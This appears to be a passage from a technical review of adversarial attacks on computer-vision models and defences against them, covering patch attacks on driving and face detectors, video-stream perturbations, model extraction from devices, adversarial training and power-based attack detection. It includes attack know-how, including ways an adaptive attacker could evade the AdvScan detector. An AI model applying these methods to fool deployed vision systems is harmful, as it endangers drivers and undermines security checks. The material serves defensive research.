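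Other sensors can also help, since a printed pattern that fools a camera doesn't change what a radar or laser scanner measures. But they help only if the software uses them for the same task, and the Tesla's lane detection did not use them. Sign recognition also often seems to rely on the camera. Wang and colleagues found 13 car brands with sign recognition, and 12 of them mentioned only cameras in their manuals or on their websites. A map could supply missing signs, but no map would have included the temporary signs in the car park.

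More recent studies attack complete driving systems, mostly in simulation. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) tested attacks in CARLA, a driving simulator, and judged them by measures such as how much of its route the car completed. Attacks that made a car stop without reason often worked on several driving systems, while attacks with other goals required more work for each system. Detailed knowledge of the target therefore seems to matter more to an attacker who wants to steer a car than to one who wants to stop it.

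*Off the Rails* (2026) tested patches against planners, the networks that choose a car's path. On one recorded drive, a patch raised the collision rate of the planner DiffusionDrive from 16.7% to 33.3%. The physical patches mainly caused frontal collisions. No planner left the road or drove the wrong way, with or without a patch.

*Beyond Crash* (2026) mounts the attack on a moving vehicle, which carries a screen with changing patches meant to lead the car behind it along a route chosen by the attacker. The physical test used a small model car controlled by a driving network on a separate server, so the setup was much less like a production car than those in the sign tests.

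### Attacks inside the video stream

If the attacker can alter the images after the camera has taken them, printing, distance and lighting no longer weaken the perturbation. Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström (2022), in *A Man-in-the-Middle Attack against Object Detection Systems*, placed a small computer between a robot's USB camera and its detector. The device adds a universal perturbation to every frame, so the attacker doesn't have to break into the robot's operating system. The attacker can also change the perturbation without printing anything.

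Wu and colleagues calculate their perturbation from the gradient of the target detector, a version of YOLO. They conclude that their approach requires no assumption about access to the detector, but this is true only of adding the perturbation. A recovered model could supply the gradient needed to calculate it.

Adversarial attacks can cause large errors in driving networks. In *UniAda*, Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2026) used the weights of three driving networks to calculate a single faint pattern for each of 14 recorded drives. The patterns changed both steering and speed, with average steering errors of 29.2, 25.6 and 3.54 degrees across the three networks. Because the tests used recorded video, a wrong turn did not change the next picture, and the networks could not correct their course.

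Nguyen and colleagues ran FGSM and PGD live on a small robot car that follows a track at walking pace. They assumed that the attacker had already broken into the robot and had white-box access to its steering network. They compared these attacks with simpler ones:

| Attack | Average steering deviation | Drop in frame rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.018 | – |
| Random noise added to the picture | 0.196 | 1.2% |
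| FGSM | 0.272 | 21.1% |
| False lane lines projected onto the track | 0.274 | None |
| Picture replaced by an artificial road | 0.342 | 0.8% |
| PGD | 0.419 | 68.5% |
| Steering command overwritten | 0.723 | 0.3% |

The team warns against ranking the attacks by severity because they have different aims. The deviation also doesn't show whether the robot left the track. Still, FGSM moved the steering no more than a projector did, and the projector required no access to the robot's software. An attacker who can overwrite the steering command has little need for an adversarial example, except perhaps to make the fault look like an ordinary mistake by the network.

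FGSM had a perturbation budget of about 57/255, seven times the common 8/255. PGD started from random noise within the same budget, then took ten steps, each a hundredth of the budget. These steps could change a pixel value by at most a tenth of the budget, so most of the perturbation was probably random noise. PGD caused a larger steering deviation than FGSM, but this is weak evidence that its gradients worked better.

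PGD also took so much computing time that the robot's frame rate fell to less than a third of its usual level, which a monitor could easily detect. A universal perturbation like that of Wu and colleagues avoids this slowdown because the attacker calculates it in advance.

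## Defences when the attacker has the model

A developer can protect a vision model by keeping its weights secret, which denies an attacker exact gradients. Training the model to withstand altered images also helps, even after the weights have leaked. In their review of AI on phones, Huang and colleagues list only defences that hide the model, tie it to one app or prove who owns it, none of which makes the model harder to fool.

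### Encryption and secure hardware

Encryption at rest scrambles the model file in storage, so someone who has the file but not the key can't use it. Once an app has decrypted the model to run it, however, tools such as ModelXtractor and AdvDroid can copy it from the phone's memory, as Huang and colleagues describe. Other protections cover more of the model's life on the device, but each has gaps:

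| Protection | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption at rest | Reading the model from an app package or a switched-off device | Copying the decrypted model from memory |
| Encrypted memory | Reading the memory chips directly | Malicious software that receives decrypted data; power measurements |
| Secure hardware | Reading the protected part, even with control of the operating system | Reading any part of the model that runs elsewhere |
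| Obfuscation | Searching for model files and converting them automatically | Observing the model as it runs |

A processor with encrypted memory scrambles data before writing it to the memory chips and unscrambles it when reading it back. A cold boot attack like the one on the Raspberry Pi would then recover only scrambled data, as long as the key never leaves the processor. GuardiaNN, a research system for phone processors, keeps the model encrypted in main memory and decrypts it only inside a protected area. The processor still calculates with the decrypted weights, so its power consumption can reveal something about them.

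A trusted execution environment, a protected area of hardware, has little memory and often can't use the graphics processor, so many designs protect only part of the model. NNSplitter, for instance, puts 0.002% of the weights in secure hardware. Without those weights, the model's accuracy falls to 10%.

Exposed weights may be useful to an attacker even if the model's accuracy is low. In Qaiss and colleagues' experiments, adversarial examples made with copies that combined recovered and retrained layers worked better against the original model than those made with ordinary surrogates. An attacker with nearly all of a model's weights might also repair the rest by retraining. A test of NNSplitter against adversarial attacks would have to include this retraining.

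Some designs keep the whole model secret but let the graphics processor do the heavy calculations on disguised weights. ArrowMatch, an attack on language models protected this way, identified the private weights by comparing their directions with those of public models. Its developers then proposed a stronger disguise, ArrowCloak, but undoing the disguise inside the secure hardware took 40.7% of the running time. The attack relied on the private model resembling a public one, as vision models in apps often do.

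Huang and colleagues conclude that secure hardware is still hard to deploy widely because phones differ in their processors, model formats and software. No widely adopted system lets an ordinary app developer run any model inside secure hardware.

### Disguising the model

Obfuscation changes how a model looks without changing what it computes. ModelObfuscator renames the layers, hides the weights and adds misleading connections. This slows the model by about 1% and uses about 20% more memory. Its developers later found that an attacker could recover the hidden information by monitoring the model as it ran. Their next tool, DynaMO, reduced the share of weights that an attacker could extract from 98.76% to 52.52%, according to Huang and colleagues.

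*NeuroUnlock* (Ahmadi, Alrahis and colleagues, 2022) tested a disguise for hiding a network's architecture from someone monitoring a graphics card. The disguise splits layers into smaller ones, adds layers that contribute nothing and inserts layers that pass their input on unchanged. The network's output stays the same, but its timing and memory traffic resemble those of a different network. Because the disguising tool followed patterns, the team could train a translation network on pairs of original and disguised architectures. Translation about halved the errors in the sequence of layers.

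NeuroUnlock recovers only the architecture, so the attacker still has to train a surrogate model's weights on public data. In attacks on a VGG-11 classifier, adversarial examples from a surrogate with the recovered architecture succeeded 51.7% more often on average than those from one with the disguised architecture. Knowing the architecture seems to have helped much more here than against Mądry and colleagues' hardened CIFAR10 model.

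The attacker in this study had privileged access to the graphics card and a copy of the disguising tool. Ahmadi and colleagues also proposed choosing the changes at random, which made their attack about half as effective. Special hardware that hides the pattern of memory accesses gives stronger protection but makes a network about ten times slower.

All disguises share a basic weakness. The model must still produce the right answers, so the device has to undo or work around the disguise during each calculation, and someone who controls the device can try to observe this.

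### Fooling face detectors without their weights

Even if a model were kept completely secret, an attacker could still use surrogates. In *Got My “Invisibility” Patch*, Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2025) designed paper patches that hide a face from detectors whose internals they did not know. They combined three public face detectors to map which parts of a picture such models rely on, then designed the patches to draw the models' attention away from the face. The 5 by 6 cm patches went on the wearer's cheeks and left the eyes, nose and mouth visible.

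The patches worked on the camera apps of four phones and a laptop, a photo editor, the payment app Alipay and a surveillance camera. Patches with random patterns did not hide the wearer. These product tests were demonstrations and did not measure success rates. The team measured those on two research detectors, using 200 photos for each distance from the camera, and reached 97.5% at 60 cm. At that distance, adding a second public model improved the attack by 40%, and adding a third improved it by another 12%.

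Ma and colleagues concede that people may notice the patches. Patches 3 or 4 cm wide were much less effective, so an attacker can't simply make them smaller. The attack made Alipay report that it could not find a face, which protects the account, but it made the surveillance camera stop taking the wearer's temperature. Keeping the weights secret would not have prevented either result, although the study doesn't show how much better the attack would have worked with the weights.

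### Adversarial training

Adversarial training prepares a model for an attacker who has its weights. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that give a low average loss on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that give a low loss even after an attacker has changed each image in the most damaging way:

min over θ of E[ max over η of J(θ, x + η, y) ], with every |ηᵢ| ≤ ε

Here E is the average over the training images and their labels, while η and ε are again the change to an image and its budget. The attacker looks for the change within the budget that maximises the loss, and the developer adjusts the weights to minimise the resulting loss.

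Nobody can calculate the exact maximum loss for a large network, so developers usually estimate it with PGD. Seven steps of PGD require seven extra forward and backward passes for each batch, so training takes about eight times as much computation. One step takes less, but the network may then learn to produce misleading gradients, as Tramèr and colleagues' Inception model did.

The order of the minimum and maximum means that the attacker chooses the perturbation η after the developer has chosen the weights θ, just as someone with a recovered model would. The model is therefore trained against an attacker who has the weights, so leaking them doesn't undermine the defence. However, the defence protects only against the kinds of change included in training, and it weakens when changes exceed the budget.

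### What robustness costs a classifier

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 adversarially trained classifiers with ordinary ones. The table gives the most robust model for each test, measured with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks:

| Test and budget | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Best ordinary classifier, without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.5% |
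| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.0% |

Under attack, the 2024 model in the table is almost 30 percentage points more accurate on CIFAR-10 than Mądry and colleagues' hardened model from 2017, even though it faced a stronger set of attacks. But the best ImageNet model still misclassifies more than a third of the altered pictures, even when the attacker has only half the CIFAR-10 budget. The best model on CIFAR-100, which has the same kind of small pictures as CIFAR-10 but ten times as many classes, misclassifies more than half.

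Adversarial training also causes more mistakes on ordinary pictures. The best robust ImageNet model in the table is 12.2 percentage points less accurate than the best ordinary one. Part of this gap comes from comparing different architectures. When Bunzel matched each robust ImageNet model with an ordinary model of the same basic architecture, the average gap was 8.5 points. For the 41 CIFAR-10 models he could match directly, it was 7.9 points. He complains that papers on robust models rarely report this comparison, so a company can't judge how much accuracy it would lose by using one.

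Although the comparison appeared in July 2026, its newest robust model dates from 2024, so better ones may already exist.

### Training detectors against patches

A classifier trained to resist pixel changes of 8/255 may still fail against a printed patch, which can have any colours. Detectors need training that includes patches, such as the method in *PBCAT* (2025). *PBCAT* reports that an FCOS detector trained this way kept an AP50 of 58.0% on photographs of people under a patch attack, 28.1 percentage points higher than with adversarial training on perturbations of the whole image. The training patches changed pixel values by at most 32/255, so the detector gained some protection against patches much stronger than those it had trained on.

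Adversarial training doesn't always protect a detector against attacks that differ from those it was trained on. *AdROD* (2026), a paper on detectors for self-driving cars, compares two adversarially trained detectors under a semi-transparent perturbation that covers the whole sign. One detector had trained on stop signs with solid patches, and the other on people with solid patches. The second did noticeably worse because both the object and the type of patch differed from its training data. Developers can't expect to train on every pattern an attacker might print.

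Other defences locate the patch and remove it, or limit how much a small area of the picture can influence the result. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) lists scores from 45.7% for one such method to 93.5% for another, but the methods were tested on different image collections and against different attacks, so the scores don't show which defence is best. The survey also describes DetectorGuard, which is mathematically proven to be robust against certain patches that hide objects. Such a proof holds even against an attacker who has the weights, but only for patches that meet its assumptions.

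### Testing with an attacker who knows the defence

A defence without a proof of robustness needs a demanding test. Athalye and colleagues defeated defences that mask gradients by building a separate attack for each one. These defences had looked strong in their original evaluations because the attacks used did not account for how each defence worked.

Tests of a defence should assume an attacker who knows exactly how it works and adapts to it. This is especially important for recovered models, because someone who can copy a network from a device can often copy the defence around it too. A standard attack such as PGD may fail only because nobody has adjusted its loss or gradient for the defence.

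*Auto-ART* (2026) describes a program that automatically screens models for masked gradients before the main evaluation, partly by comparing the results of white-box and black-box attacks. Such screening can catch a misleading score, but a clean result doesn't prove that a model is robust, because an unusual defence may require an attack that no program includes.

### Ad-YOLO and the extra class

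The detector Ad-YOLO shows how much the choice of attack matters. In *Adversarial YOLO*, Ji, Feng and colleagues (2021) modified YOLOv2 to keep detecting people who wear adversarial patches. They added a "patch" class to the detector's last layer and trained the detector on images with both the person and the patch labelled. It could then report both, with almost no extra computing time.

The team needed many different patches for training. They made some against YOLOv2, retrained YOLOv2 on pictures containing those patches, attacked the new version and repeated the cycle. They ran five attacks on each of four versions of the detector and saved ten patches from each run, for a total of 200. They used 160 for training and 40 for testing.

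For the white-box test, the team made a new patch for each finished detector. The table gives the average precision for people, together with results for the three retrained versions of YOLOv2, which had no patch class:

| Detector | Without a patch | With a patch made for that detector |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 88.13% | 33.93% |
| YOLOv2, three retrained versions | 86.44% to 87.45% | 56.38% to 61.65% |
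| Ad-YOLO | 86.91% | 80.30% |

(The figures without a patch for the retrained versions come from a slightly different comparison, in which YOLOv2 scored 88.03%.)

Ad-YOLO lost less than seven points under attack, while YOLOv2 lost more than 54. In normal use, mAP fell slightly, from 73.05% to 72.35% on a general collection with 20 object classes.

The patch class may not fully explain Ad-YOLO's results. The team trained Ad-YOLO on 160 patches made against all four versions of the detector, a wider range than it had used to create the retrained versions. A fair control would have been an ordinary YOLOv2 trained on the same 160 patches without the extra class. The 40 test patches were also less independent than they seem, because many probably came from the same runs as the training patches.

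The larger problem is that both detectors were tested with the same method of attack, which lowers the objectness score. That works well against YOLOv2, but Ad-YOLO also uses objectness to report the patch. The attack may therefore have been optimised partly to hide the patch, which is unnecessary for an attacker who only wants to hide the person.

An attacker who knew about the extra class could lower only the "person" score, or try to make the detector label the person's box as "patch". The second attack would use the defence to remove the person from the output, but it would still reveal the patch. To avoid a patch alarm as well, the attacker would have to suppress both labels, which is probably harder.

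Ji and colleagues describe no attack of this kind, and nobody seems to have published one since. The 80.30% is therefore good evidence that Ad-YOLO resists attackers who use the standard patch method, but an attacker who adapts to Ad-YOLO might do much better. The physical tests don't settle this either, because they used patches from the existing collection rather than new ones made for Ad-YOLO.

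### Detecting an attack from power consumption

Some defences leave the model unchanged and try to recognise adversarial examples as they arrive. *AdvScan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2026) does this using the power consumption of microcontrollers, the small processors in simple devices. The method suits a company that has licensed a model but can't inspect its weights. It protects the device using the same physical leakage that attackers use to recover weights.

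Before deployment, AdvScan records the power consumption for about 100 ordinary inputs of each class. One recording from each class becomes the template, and its correlation with the others shows how much normal recordings vary. When a new input arrives, AdvScan compares its recording with the template for the class the model predicted. It raises an alarm if the probability of an ordinary input differing at least that much from the template is below 0.00001.

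In tests on two microcontrollers, AdvScan detected 99.984% of adversarial examples made with FGSM, PGD and a third method. Among 318,400 inputs, it missed 40 attacks and raised no false alarms. The check took about 1.6 milliseconds, compared with about 1 millisecond for the model itself. A threshold of 0.00001 should still produce roughly one false alarm per 100,000 ordinary inputs. A camera that classifies ten pictures a second would process that many in less than three hours.

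Paul and Zuzak also tested an attacker who knows AdvScan's method and threshold. The attacker starts with a large perturbation and shrinks it until AdvScan no longer flags the input. By then, the model always classified the input correctly again. The tests used only one representative picture from MNIST and one from CIFAR-10, and the paper gives the number of trials as 20,500 in one place and 500 in another.

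This attacker knows the defence but barely adapts to it. Shrinking a perturbation does not make the power consumption look normal. An attacker with a recovered model could instead keep the wrong label while pushing the network's activations towards those of ordinary pictures of that class. According to the paper, unusual activations cause the unusual power consumption, so making the activations more normal should do the same for the power consumption. The attacker could calculate the necessary gradients without a formula for the power consumption.

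The paper's evidence for that explanation is weaker than its detection results. In one experiment, pictures of a 0 altered so that the classifier read them as a 6 produced unusual values in the last layer. But the experiment compared them with ordinary 0s, and a genuine 6 would also differ from those. The power test did use the template for 6, so adversarial examples may still leave traces that are hard to remove. An attack on the network's internal values would show how hard these traces are to remove.

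### Do real attackers need the weights?

Researchers disagree about how much effort to put into defending against white-box attacks. In 2022 Apruzzese and colleagues argued that real attackers seldom compute gradients, and in 2024 Grosse and colleagues questioned whether attackers often have the access that papers assume. Several cases support this view. Stickers that apparently required no gradients led a Tesla into the wrong lane, and tampering with image preparation broke most of the phone apps in one study.

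Huang and colleagues argue that the main difficulty in attacking a model on a phone is delivering the altered image, not obtaining the model from one's own device. If they are right, hiding the weights hinders only the easiest part of the attack, although it may still protect the developer's investment in the model.

The case for stronger defences is that recovery is becoming easier and has to succeed only once. BTD handled one family of processors in 2022, and NeuroDeX handled two by 2025. An attacker can share a recovered model, and one copy can be used to attack every device that runs it. Recovering a phone's image scanner may take considerable skill, but once someone publishes a copy, other attackers need only that copy. A low number of known attacks today is therefore weak evidence of the risk after a copy becomes public.

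Adversarial training makes a classifier less accurate on unaltered pictures, so the disagreement has practical consequences. Suppose a company is choosing between the best ordinary ImageNet classifier and the most robust one, and every attack on the ordinary classifier succeeds. The robust classifier would make fewer mistakes overall only if attackers altered more than about 16% of pictures. If a mistake caused by an attacker did 100 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the robust classifier would be the better choice once attackers altered about 0.2% of pictures.

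Few products are likely to reach the first figure, but a filter that strangers try to evade could reach the second. Adversarial training makes most sense for such a filter, because the attacker supplies the picture and can try again. Users of a plant-recognition app have little reason to fool the model, so the accuracy lost through adversarial training would probably do more harm than the attacks.
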